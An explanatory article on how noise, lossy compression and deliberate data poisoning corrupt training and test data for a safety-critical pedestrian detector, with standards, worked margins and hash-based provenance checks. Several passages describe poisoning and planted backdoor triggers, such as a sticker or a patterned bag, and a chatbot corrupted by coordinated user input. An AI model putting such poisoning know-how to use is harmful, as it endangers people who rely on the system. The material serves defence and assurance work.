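# Protecting training and test data from noise, lossy compression and poisoning in safety-critical machine learning

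## How data can be altered between the sensor and the safety case

Machine learning builds software from examples. Engineers run a program that adjusts a model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the model's outputs match the answers attached to a large collection of data. They use this method for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, such as finding a pedestrian in a photograph. Reviewers can check the code of an ordinary software component against a written specification, but according to the US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a learned component's specification is its set of training examples.

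When a machine-learning component can hurt people, its developers train the model on one part of the data and test it on another, then use the test results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Damaged training data can produce a worse model, and damaged test data can make a bad model look good, in both cases without causing a crash or an error message.

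Data can be damaged by natural noise (unintended error in recorded inputs or labels), lossy compression (storing data in fewer bits by permanently discarding detail) or data poisoning (deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns). The National Academies point out that most machine learning work starts with data already collected, whereas safety engineering has to state requirements for how the data is collected.

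In an invented example, a carmaker wants a detector that finds pedestrians in images from a forward-facing camera, so that the car can brake for them. Its engineers capture raw images, 1,000,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. They compress the images for storage and send the compressed copies to a contractor, whose staff draw a box around every pedestrian. These numbers, and all others given for this detector, are illustrative. A similar real system is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its complete safety case, which follows the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021).

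### From the lens to the next update

Errors start at the camera. The sensor adds noise in dim light, rain and fog scatter light before it reaches the camera, and a person far down the road may be ambiguous even in a clean image. An attacker can also corrupt data at this stage without breaking into a computer. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, lists manipulated sensors as one source of bad data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds another, an intruder on the connection who controls the data during collection.

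*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rates how likely each kind of attack is on each part of a pedestrian detection system. It rates the likelihood of tampering as high at the source of the raw images and at the channel that brings them in, and as medium everywhere else. The ratings are the team's judgement, not a count of attacks, but the reasoning is clear, since an error that enters first passes through every later step.

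The images are then transferred from a disk in the test car to the carmaker's servers. Copying can stop partway, frames can go missing, and a conversion tool can change the format without recording the change. Intruders can also replace files. ETSI treats every exchange of data as an opportunity for loss of integrity, and a project has many exchanges because suppliers, cloud providers and labelling firms all hold copies.

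Images are compressed to save storage space. At 12 megabytes per raw image, the carmaker's collection takes up about 12.6 terabytes, which ten-to-one compression reduces to roughly 1.3. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes lossy methods as discarding redundant or imperceptible detail. But common image formats were designed for human viewers, and a neural network may rely on faint texture that a person never notices. Storage media also decay, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) notes. Anyone with a stolen password may also be able to edit the stored data.

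The contractor's staff now draw boxes on the compressed images. They can miss a pedestrian, place a box badly or choose the wrong class, and any of these errors can harm the finished detector. Compression can cause a missed label by blurring a dark figure into the hedge behind it. Many developers now use a model to propose labels, but Abbaspour and colleagues warn that such models err unpredictably, which makes human review slow. ETSI sees this processing stage as the greatest opportunity for both deliberate and accidental harm, because the people who do the work need access to the raw data and the labels. Outsourcing adds risk, particularly where one subcontractor handles data for several companies.

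Engineers try to undo some of these alterations by deleting corrupt files, duplicates and images that look statistically odd. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious items before training. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an emergency stop or a half-hidden pedestrian is also a statistical outlier, so a filter that removes every outlier removes them too. Both are right, because somebody crouching behind a parked van at dusk looks odd for some of the same reasons that a tampered image might.

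Engineers next divide the images. The training set is the data a model learns from, the validation set is the data they use to choose between models, and the test set is the data they hold back to measure the chosen one. (Names vary, unhelpfully. In AMLAS "development data" trains the model, while Abbaspour and colleagues use "development dataset" for the validation set.)

A careless split lets information leak between the training and test sets. If the camera films one pedestrian for five seconds at ten frames a second, a random split in the carmaker's proportions would put about two of the fifty frames in the test set and forty-eight near-copies in the training set, so the detector could pass by memorising that person. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test portions often cover the same places. When researchers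 separated the portions by geography, the measured performance of map-building models dropped significantly, so the earlier scores had been too high even though nobody had altered the images.

Data can also be altered in preparing and training a model. Engineers commonly shrink images to the size a network accepts, which discards detail, as compression does, and can easily go unrecorded. A developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model also inherits the effects of any changes to the data it was trained on. The model may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input includes a chosen trigger, such as a particular sticker. ETSI cites experiments in which attackers degraded a model by changing only the order of its training examples.

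During testing, a fault or an intruder can change the images, the labels or the score. ETSI considers the security of the test set as important as that of the training set, even though no model learns from the test set. The National Academies suggest that a separate team collect the verification data.

Once the detector is in use in cars, developers flag images that it got wrong, send them for relabelling, retrain and release an update. Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel, and they put Tesla's driving data at more than 9 billion miles by early 2026. Each cycle repeats the steps above and lets strangers affect the dataset, since anybody who walks in front of a camera may end up in it. The clearest precedent is a chatbot that learned from its users. ETSI reports that it turned offensive within 24 hours, after a coordinated campaign to feed it bad material. Under the NSA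 guidance, developers should handle new data to the same security standards as the original training data, and repeat verification and validation each time they add some.

### Noise, compression and poisoning compared

Noise is unintended and roughly random. A footnote in the NSA guidance explains that random error may distort any one result but balances out on average, while bias distorts results systematically. Suppose 1,000,000 bounding boxes are each off-centre by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The average offset is typically about 5/√1,000,000, or 0.005 pixels. If a fault in the labelling tool instead shifts every box 5 pixels to the left, the average offset is 5 pixels, and adding more data will not reduce it.

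Sensor grain is most common in night images, and missed labels are most common for small or half-hidden people. Engineers measure safety-relevant parts of the data, called subgroups, separately, and noise can therefore be heaviest in the subgroup where the detector is already weakest.

Lossy compression is deliberate and systematic. Someone chooses the setting, and the algorithm removes fine, faint detail from every file, so averaging does not restore it. Engineers who have kept the raw originals can run the same detector on both versions and compare the results. They cannot do this for noise, because they have no noiseless image.

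Poisoning is intended and aimed. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* gives a formal version. The attacker turns a training set D into D′ = D ∪ Δ, where Δ holds the injected, altered or mislabelled samples and stays within a budget, |Δ| ≤ ε. The attacker chooses Δ to maximise the trained model's loss, a measure of its error, either generally or on selected inputs, while keeping D′ statistically close enough to D to get past data-validation checks. (Strictly, the union sign covers only additions; the same work counts deletion and alteration as poisoning too.)

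Zhang and colleagues report that poisoning 5 to 10 per cent of the data can significantly degrade a model. For the carmaker, that would be 50,000 to 100,000 images. An attacker who wants to cause one specific misclassification may need far fewer, and ETSI cites experiments that succeeded with a very small number of poisoned points.

The requirement to stay close to D also weakens the NSA guidance's rule of thumb that gradual change in a deployed model suggests natural drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. A patient attacker has good reason to avoid abrupt change. It is hard to know how often anyone tries this. As of 2021, ETSI had found no published case in which a compromised data supply chain did substantial real-world harm, but it noted that such attacks are hard to detect, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

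Because of these differences, a check that works for noise can miss poisoning. Inspecting 1,000 random training images gives a useful estimate of the label error rate. If 3 per cent of all images are mislabelled, the sample should contain about 30 of them, give or take 5. But if an attacker has altered 500 images in a set of one million, a sample of the same size has about a 61 per cent chance (0.9995 to the power 1,000) of containing none of them. Even if it does contain one, the inspector may see nothing wrong with it.

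| | Natural noise | Lossy compression | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | None | To save space or time | To change the model's behaviour |
| Pattern | Roughly random, heavier in hard conditions | The same kind of loss in every file | A chosen few images, or one kind of image |
| Example in the pedestrian detector | Grain at night, a missing box | Distant figures blurred into the background | 500 images with a planted trigger |
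| Average test score | Usually somewhat lower | Can hold steady while distant pedestrians suffer | Can hold steady until the trigger appears |
| Suitable check | Error rates from samples, by subgroup | One detector on raw and compressed copies | Records of origin, plus a search for planted behaviour |

### Changing the detector and changing the verdict

Altered training data change what a model does. ETSI describes an experiment in which researchers added malicious samples to a medical dataset used to set doses of an anticoagulant. A relatively small number of these samples greatly changed the dose for more than half of the patients.

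Altering the test data changes what people believe about the model but not the model itself. Suppose the carmaker's test images show 1,000 distant pedestrians at night and the detector finds 900, a miss rate of 10 per cent. If the annotators overlooked 80 of the 100 that the detector missed, which is plausible because darkness makes pedestrians hard for both to spot, the labels list only 920 pedestrians. The recorded miss rate is then 20 in 920, or about 2.2 per cent, although the detector still misses 10 per cent of the pedestrians. A defect shared by the training and test images is even harder to notice, because it biases the detector and the labels used to check it in the same direction.

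The safety case then includes the false figure of 2.2 per cent. Under the definition that Hawkins and colleagues adopt, the safety case's argument applies to a given application in a given operating environment. Its top-level claim might be that the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. Narrower claims about requirements, data, training and testing support that claim, and evidence supports the narrower claims. If the evidence is wrong, an assessor can find no fault in the reasoning and still approve an unsafe car.

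A thorough safety case can still omit a threat. The SMIRK safety case rests on 34 separate items of evidence, but none of them addresses data poisoning. Borg and colleagues do not discuss security at all because the automotive standard they worked from, ISO 21448, excludes hostile attacks.

### Integrity, completeness and representativeness

The Safety-Critical Systems Club defines data integrity as data being "correct, true and unaltered", but its glossary also quotes an aviation standard under which data have integrity if nothing has corrupted or altered them since their original entry or the latest authorised amendment. Lossy compression always breaks integrity under the first definition, but not under the second once a manager has approved it. The second definition also treats a box that an annotator drew in the wrong place as sound, provided nobody alters it afterwards.

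Neither definition is much use for judging the pedestrian detector. A more workable one is that data have integrity when they still carry their intended meaning and are unaltered since capture except by known, recorded and assessed operations. Compression that was approved and logged but never tested does not meet this definition, because it has not been assessed.

Abbaspour and colleagues list completeness and representativeness as separate dataset properties, alongside integrity, in ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive specification for AI safety. A complete dataset contains everything the task needs. A representative one matches the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, light and speeds in which the system is meant to work. If every training image is intact and correctly labelled but none shows a night scene, the dataset has perfect integrity but is incomplete for a car that drives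 after dark. If developers then add 10,000 night images, the dataset includes night driving but still does not represent the car's use, because those images make up 1 per cent of the total and a third of the driving happens at night.

A dataset can also pass a coverage audit with a backdoor inside it, because an attacker can alter 500 images without changing the counts of night scenes, wet roads and crossings. Improving one property of a dataset can weaken another. If the carmaker deletes 4,000 of the 10,000 night images because their labels look doubtful, the remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the detector has only 6,000 night images to learn from.

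## Turning safety requirements into data requirements

Whether the carmaker should delete 4,000 doubtful night images depends on how many night images the detector needs and how accurate their labels must be. A data quality requirement is a written, checkable condition of this kind, derived from the system's safety requirements. Several standards and one law call for such requirements. These documents differ widely in legal force, and most do not mention compression or poisoning, so developers have to identify those problems themselves.

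### UL 4600

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard lists the topics that a safety case must address but does not set performance criteria or acceptable levels of risk.

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" that the drafters graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, describes it as a list of "Did you think of that?" items. One item is black tyre tread on fresh black tarmac.

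A developer may set aside a prompt that does not apply, but excluding a condition from the operational design domain does not remove the need to address it. The scope statement for the third edition (UL, 2023) gives the example of a company that excludes snow but must still argue that its vehicle can end a trip safely when snow falls without warning. Similarly, a carmaker that excluded unlit roads would have to explain what its car does when the street lights fail.

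The UL standard's scope statement covers the effects of "inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data", including test data and machine learning training data, as well as defects in the functions that collect and process data. Sensor noise and label errors count as bad data, while a badly chosen compression step could count as either bad data or a processing defect. Poisoning is harder to place because the standard requires a security plan and includes some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles, but otherwise leaves out the details of information security. Physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, are in scope. If an intruder edits the training files, the standard covers the consequences, because the data are now incorrect, but offers little on how to keep the intruder out. For guidance on prevention, developers have to turn to ISO/SAE 21434, which *Achieving the Safety and Security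 of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) identifies as the primary security standard for road vehicles.

UL's public summaries do not reproduce the clause on machine learning data. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) places sensing, perception and machine learning in sections 8.3 to 8.5 of the voting draft. A developer has to check the standard itself to see whether those sections mention noise, compression or poisoning by name. UL lets registered visitors read it online for free.

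UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* confirms that UL 4600 is voluntary. To conform, a company audits itself and then brings in an independent assessor, who may be one of its own employees. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the main contributors, describes the assessor's work as mainly an audit of completeness and traceability. Because the standard is written for cars that nobody is supervising, it would not formally cover the pedestrian detector if the detector only assists a human driver, though the carmaker could still use the standard's prompts.

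### ISO/PAS 8800 and a worked example

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a voluntary, publicly available specification. Unlike UL 4600, it applies to ordinary production cars, so it covers the pedestrian detector. Its contents list shows that clause 11 covers the dataset life cycle, from safety analysis through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. The safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's sixteen pages.

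Hawkins (2025) explains in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* that the clause requires developers to look for insufficiencies in a dataset, find their root causes and judge whether they could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. Developers must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate each insufficiency, each traceable to a safety requirement. For the pedestrian detector, the insufficiency might be that many distant figures at night have no label. The root cause would be that the contractor's staff worked from compressed images. The detector could then learn to treat faint figures as background, and the countermeasure would be to have staff label the raw images.

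Hawkins works through an example with a detector for stop signs. The vehicle-level analysis produces a requirement that the detector find stop signs correctly in 95 per cent of frames in which one stands within 80 metres. From this and two further requirements, on false detections and on position, Hawkins derives a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The detector must reach that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Five data requirements follow:

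- images representative of those from the car's own camera;
- only signs found on UK roads;
- boxes that contain the whole sign, even where something hides part of it;
- equal numbers of each sign;
- samples of every viable combination of conditions.

The example shows how easily altered data can meet a reasonable-looking requirement. The team collected about 52,000 images in Germany with a different camera from the one on the target car. They justified the first requirement by arguing that the two cameras perform comparably and produce images of identical resolution. But an image put through ten-to-one lossy compression has as many pixels as the original, so comparing resolution would not catch the loss of a distant sign's edges.

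The requirement on boxes has a similar gap, since a box around the whole photograph would satisfy it. It also gives no tolerable error rate, although the team does check boxes by random sampling. The last requirement is demanding because the six listed conditions, with three or four levels each, give 1,728 combinations. Across the dataset's 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 cases to cover, more than there are images, although some combinations will not be viable. The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones.

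None of the five requirements concerns an attacker. The example deals with errors that arise from the model's own limitations, so it does not prove that ISO/PAS 8800 ignores poisoning. Abbaspour and colleagues report that data integrity is one of the specification's dataset properties. Working from that property could lead a developer to consider poisoning, but copying the example would not.

### Aviation, AMLAS and the AI Act

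European aviation guidance comes closest to a rule about compression. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Its objectives DM-01 to DM-07 cover data management, from collection and labelling to preparation, splitting and verification. Under DM-04, data must still meet the quality requirements after any transformation. A carmaker following that rule would have to check its images again after compressing them, even if it had already checked them at capture.

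However, DM-04 protects only against problems covered by the requirements it refers to. If no requirement covers detail on distant figures, the compressed images will pass. Issue 02 partly compensates for this with objectives LM-11 and LM-12, on the stability of the learning process and the trained model, and with separate objectives on information security.

A concept paper is guidance, but EASA moved towards formal provisions in November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, and took comments into February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the general provisions to particular fields of aviation. Such proposals are not binding until EASA adopts them.

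AMLAS has no legal force either, but it offers the most direct procedure for writing data requirements. In its data management stage, developers write and justify requirements under the headings of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They then generate separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, record how they did so, check the datasets against the requirements and include the results in the safety case. Hawkins uses the same four headings for the stop-sign detector. Label errors belong under accuracy, and compression could come under relevance, because a compressed training image no longer resembles what the camera delivers on the road. A poisoned image, however, can be relevant, accurately labelled and part of a balanced, complete set.

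The European Union's AI Act is the only binding text of the five. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It also covers preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. Article 15(5) requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which it calls "data poisoning". A draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is meant to supply technical detail for Article 15(5).

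*Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), a study of automated inspection for high-risk medical devices, draws on the Act and existing technical standards to derive concrete duties, such as documenting preprocessing and exclusion rules, controlling access to stored data, and keeping version histories and audit trails through every transformation. These duties are sensible, but much of their detail comes from the standards rather than the Act.

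Articles 10 and 15 do not bind the carmaker directly, because Article 2(2) exempts AI in products under EU vehicle and aviation approval law from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws. For systems that the Act covers directly, the 2024 text applied the high-risk duties from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so developers should check the current consolidated text rather than older summaries.

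| Text and legal force | Natural noise | Lossy compression | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, published scope (voluntary) | Named in general terms, as inaccurate sensor, training and test data | By implication, through data processing functions | By implication, through incorrect data; most security detail excluded |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11 as Hawkins lists it (voluntary) | By implication, through dataset insufficiencies | By implication, through dataset insufficiencies | By implication, through data integrity |
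| EASA Issue 02 (guidance) | By implication, through data quality and stability | By implication, but closely, through DM-04 | By implication, through information security |
| AMLAS, data management stage (guidance) | Label errors named under accuracy; sensor noise by implication | By implication, through relevance | Silent |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(5) (law, but not directly for cars or aircraft) | Named in general terms, as errors | By implication, through data preparation | Named |

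*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a research proposal, addresses sensor noise more plainly than any of these texts. It adapted ISO 26262, the older standard for failures in vehicle electronics. One of its suggested additions would require developers to analyse and quantify the uncertainty in a dataset, including the effects of sensor noise.

### From a hazard to a tolerable miss rate

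No standard in the table gives the carmaker a number, so its engineers have to derive one. All the figures that follow are illustrative.

The hazard is that the car fails to brake at night for a person in its path. At 72 kilometres an hour, the car covers 20 metres a second. On a wet road, where it can decelerate at 5 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Half a second of processing and brake delay adds another 10. The detector must therefore find the person before the car comes within 50 metres. If engineers allow the previous 20 metres for detection, a camera running at ten frames a second captures ten frames in that distance. They should therefore measure the detector's performance on the subgroup of pedestrians 50 to 70 metres away at night.

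Suppose the safety team will tolerate one such failure in 10 million kilometres of night driving, and that a car meets a pedestrian in its path, with a driver who has not reacted, once every 100,000 kilometres. The car then has 100 of these encounters in 10 million kilometres, so the detector may fail in 1 in 100 of them.

The next step, from whole encounters to single frames, is easy to get wrong. If the detector missed the person in 12 per cent of frames, and each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing the person in all ten frames would be 0.12¹⁰, or about 6 in 10 billion. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, Pappas, the chair of their study committee, contrasts the 95 or 97 per cent performance that may please machine learning researchers with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety-critical systems call for. If misses were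 independent, even this mediocre detector would meet the stricter figure.

But misses are not independent. Somebody in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge is hard to see in all ten frames. Engineers have to measure the dependence from recorded sequences. Suppose a twelfth of all missed frames come from encounters in which the detector never finds the person at all. With 12 per cent of frames missed, the detector then fails completely in 12 × 1/12 = 1 per cent of encounters, which is exactly the limit. So the tolerable miss rate for this subgroup is 12 per cent of frames. (This assumes that one detection is enough to trigger the brakes. A real system would probably wait for several, and the limit would have to be tighter.)

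The detector also needs a limit on false detections, because a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* reports that the UL 4600 voting draft called for both rates as evidence of acceptable perception. Such limits need careful wording. Under Hawkins's second requirement, the component shall not detect an absent stop sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, that allows a false detection in 99 frames out of 100. It presumably means that the component must be right in more than 99 per cent of frames. Even then, at ten frames a second, a 1 per cent error rate would produce a false detection every ten seconds on average, so the braking system could not act on single frames.

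### Setting the acceptance margins

The carmaker's detector missed 100 of the 1,000 distant night pedestrians in its test set, a miss rate of 10 per cent. The limit is 12 per cent, so the team seems to have a margin of 2 percentage points for noise, compression and imperfect labels.

Sampling uncertainty takes up most of that margin. A 10 per cent rate measured on 1,000 pedestrians has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 0.95 points. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit is 1.645 standard errors above the measurement, at about 11.6 per cent, which leaves a margin of 0.4 points below the 12 per cent maximum. If the team collects 4,000 such pedestrians and still measures 10 per cent, the upper limit falls to 10.8 per cent and the margin grows to 1.2 points. A larger test set therefore lets the engineers compress their images more without changing the detector.

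The team can now divide the room into acceptance margins, each being the largest loss of performance that it will tolerate from one cause. Assume that the 10 per cent came from raw images with carefully checked labels and ordinary sensor noise. Then

m₀ + u + Δₙ + Δₗ + Δ꜀ ≤ mₘₐₓ

where m₀ is the measured miss rate, u the allowance for sampling, and the three Δ terms are the margins for extra sensor noise, label errors and compression. With margins of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 points, the sum is 10 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 11.8 per cent, which leaves 0.2 in reserve.

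The reserve matters because the combined loss can be larger than the sum of the separate losses. For example, compression may do more harm to a grainy image than to a clean one. So the team must also test the finished detector with every permitted alteration applied at once, and the upper confidence limit of that result must be at most 12 per cent.

Engineers should fix the margins before they run the tests. Once they know that a cheaper storage format worsens results by 0.5 points, and how much it would save, a 0.5-point loss will start to look acceptable. They should also apply each margin to the relevant subgroup, not to the whole test set. Suppose the test images contain 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 4,000 are distant and seen at night. If a compression setting makes the model miss another 400 of those 4,000, the subgroup's miss rate rises by 10 points, but the overall rate rises by only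 0.4 points.

The team should not set such a margin for poisoning. In a subgroup of 4,000 people, a margin of 0.2 percentage points is eight people. If those eight are the only ones carrying a certain yellow bag, a detector could miss everyone with that bag and stay within the margin. The team instead has to write a requirement about unexplained changes to files and a separate test for planted behaviour.

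### Writing requirements that somebody can check

A margin limits how much the detector's performance may drop, but annotators and storage engineers need limits on the data, which the team can find by experiment. For missing labels, the team makes copies of the training set, deletes 1, 2 and 4 per cent of the boxes around distant night pedestrians, retrains the detector on each copy and measures the extra misses. It should repeat each run several times because training involves chance. If the margin is 0.3 points and the miss rate rises by that much when 2 per cent of the boxes are missing, the limit for missing labels is 2 per cent.

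The team then needs a rule for deciding whether a delivered dataset meets the requirement. An independent annotator could re-examine 2,000 randomly chosen examples of distant pedestrians at night and count the missing boxes. Forty would be exactly 2 per cent of the sample, but the true rate could easily be higher. If the team accepts the delivery only when the annotator finds 28 or fewer, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 2 per cent.

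| Threat | Acceptance margin in the subgroup | Data quality requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Natural noise: sensor | 0.4 points | Test images cover the full range of noise measured in production cameras, with at least 1,000 distant night pedestrians at the noisy end |
| Natural noise: labels | 0.3 points | No more than 2 per cent of distant night pedestrians lack a box, shown by at most 28 missing in a random sample of 2,000 |
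| Lossy compression | 0.3 points | Every image is either raw or compressed with a format, software version and setting that passed an impact analysis; the team keeps raw originals of all test images |
| Data poisoning | None | Every image and label file matches its record at capture or an approved later change, with no unexplained differences |

The requirement on sensor noise also affects the car. Hawkins's stop-sign system can reject images that are too dark or too noisy before they reach the detector, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. If the carmaker tests its detector only up to a certain noise level, the car needs a similar check to reject images above that level. Otherwise somebody could make the dataset look better by removing the worst images, even though the car would still encounter those conditions on the road.

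The last requirement has limits too. It would expose an intruder who edited 500 stored images, but not an attacker who stood in front of the camera with a printed pattern, because the resulting files would match their records. It would also miss a dishonest annotator whose work a manager had approved. The carmaker needs to test the data's content and the trained model as well.

### How much should a standard prescribe?

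Most of these texts are goal-based, meaning they state what a developer must show and leave the method open. A prescriptive standard would set the method or a numerical requirement, such as a maximum compression ratio or a second annotator for every tenth image.

The main argument for goals is that nobody knows the right numbers in general. ISO explains in its introduction that applications vary too widely, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. It therefore concentrates on helping each project build its own argument. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly recommends that standards for certification focus on the properties a trained model must have, without imposing a type of model or a training technique. It also notes that judging a dataset's quality depends strongly on the use. In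 the pedestrian example, a ratio of ten to one may be harmless when the person is 10 metres away but ruinous at 70 metres. A new file format could also make any fixed ratio obsolete.

The argument against letting developers choose the goals is that they can choose easy ones. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 makes the creator of the safety case responsible for defining what "safe" might mean. The 12 per cent limit above depends on a tolerated failure rate that the carmaker's safety team picked. A team under pressure could have picked a higher rate, and an assessor who mainly audits completeness and traceability might still find every document in order. Fixed rules are cheaper to audit, make two products easier to compare, and protect purchasers who lack the expertise to judge a long argument.

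Open goals also allow honest omissions, such as the missing evidence on poisoning in the SMIRK safety case. Prompt elements partly remedy this. Koopman says in Mobility Engineering that companies may build whatever vehicle they like but have no such flexibility "in how you describe that it's safe". UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already mixes open goals with specific requirements, since it mandates no overall design process but requires some items, such as a log of hazards.

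For altered data, that mixture seems right, with somewhat more prescription than most of the texts now contain. A standard can require every developer to address noise, lossy compression and poisoning by name, to set margins for safety-relevant subgroups before testing, and to keep enough raw data for somebody else to repeat the comparison. These rules would work for a stop-sign detector as well as for a pedestrian detector, and an assessor could check them without being an expert in either. A standard can't sensibly prescribe the margins themselves, such as 0.3 points for the carmaker's compression. Someone would also still have to make the harder judgement of whether one missed pedestrian in 10 million kilometres is tolerable at all, and a carmaker probably shouldn't make it alone.

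## Recording where data came from and proving they have not changed

An assessor who opens the carmaker's archive two years after capture has to establish that the files are the ones the camera produced. The assessor needs provenance, the record of where data came from and everything that people and programs have done to them since. Without it, nobody can check that every file matches its record at capture or an approved later change, as the carmaker requires. The same record reveals accidental damage and shows which compression setting was used on each image, so it helps against all three threats.

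### From the camera to a signed list

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one bit of the file produces a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Simpler checksums also catch accidental errors, but an attacker can adjust a doctored file until its checksum matches the original's.

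The computer in the test car should hash each image when writing it to disk. If engineers wait until the images reach the server, and a bad cable corrupts an image on the way, the hash will match the corrupted image. The 1,050,000 hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up about 34 megabytes, compared with 12.6 terabytes for the raw images.

The manifest lists the files and their hashes. It should also cover labels, capture times, exposure settings and whether each image belongs to the training, validation or test set, because an attacker can do harm by changing any of these without altering the images.

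An intruder who can replace an image can probably also replace its hash in the manifest, so the manifest needs a digital signature. The signer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format in which one signature covers the hashes of a whole bundle of files, which may include datasets as well as model weights. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the images. According to the documentation of the accompanying software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program verifies the bundle by checking the signature on the manifest, then recomputing every file's hash and comparing it with the signed one.

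The NSA guidance recommends that the original data be digitally signed, and that whoever revises it later sign the revision. It also recommends quantum-resistant algorithms. This is reasonable for a car, which may stay on the road for 15 years, because someone with a future quantum computer could otherwise forge an old signature.

A manifest describes the dataset at one moment. Later changes belong in an append-only log, in which each new entry incorporates the hash of the one before:

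hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Rewriting entry 40 changes h₄₀ and therefore every hash after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could still recompute all the hashes, so the team should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as the assessor. According to the NSA guidance, teams sometimes have to delete old material. In that case the carmaker can remove the image but keep its hash and a signed note of the reason.

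The hash of the manifest also makes a good version number. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset paper on photographs of dog mess, points out that the files behind a stable web address can change without notice, whereas an identifier computed from the contents changes whenever the contents do. A test report that quotes the manifest's hash therefore identifies exactly which 50,000 images the engineers used, which a folder name such as "test_final_v2" does not do.

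These measures detect alteration but don't prevent it, so the carmaker also needs access control. The contractor's staff need to read images and write labels, but not to overwrite images. Nobody who edits data should hold the key used to sign the manifest. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for dedicated development environments run on the principle of least privilege, which means people and programs can access only what their work requires.

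### Finding one changed image

Suppose the carmaker prepares to retrain its detector a year after capture. A program verifies the manifest's signature, then reads all 1,000,000 raw training images and recomputes their hashes, which takes about seven hours at 500 megabytes a second. It finds 999,999 matches. For frame 612377, the manifest has a hash beginning 9f3ac2, but the file on disk now gives 41d70b. (The frame and hashes are illustrative, like the carmaker's other figures.)

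To find the cause of the mismatch, the engineers look in the log for an approved change and find none. They then fetch a backup, confirm that its hash still begins 9f3ac2, and compare the two files byte by byte. If a block of 4,096 bytes has turned to zeros, they should suspect the disk. If the only difference is a neat patch of pixels on a person's coat, they have a security incident and need to find out who could write to that folder. In both cases they restore the backup and record what happened.

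The program must also look for files that are in the manifest but missing from the disk, and for files that are on the disk but missing from the manifest. Without the second check, an attacker could add 500 poisoned images undetected, because no existing file would change. Under the NSA guidance, a team should verify the data store's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database.

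Comparing every image's current hash with its recorded hash would find all the images in a set of 500 that an attacker altered, provided the attacker altered them after the hashes were recorded. Inspecting 1,000 images chosen at random from the full dataset would probably miss all 500.

The main limit of hashing is that it can show that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that the file was correct at that time. For example, an image taken through a rain-smeared lens would still match its recorded hash.

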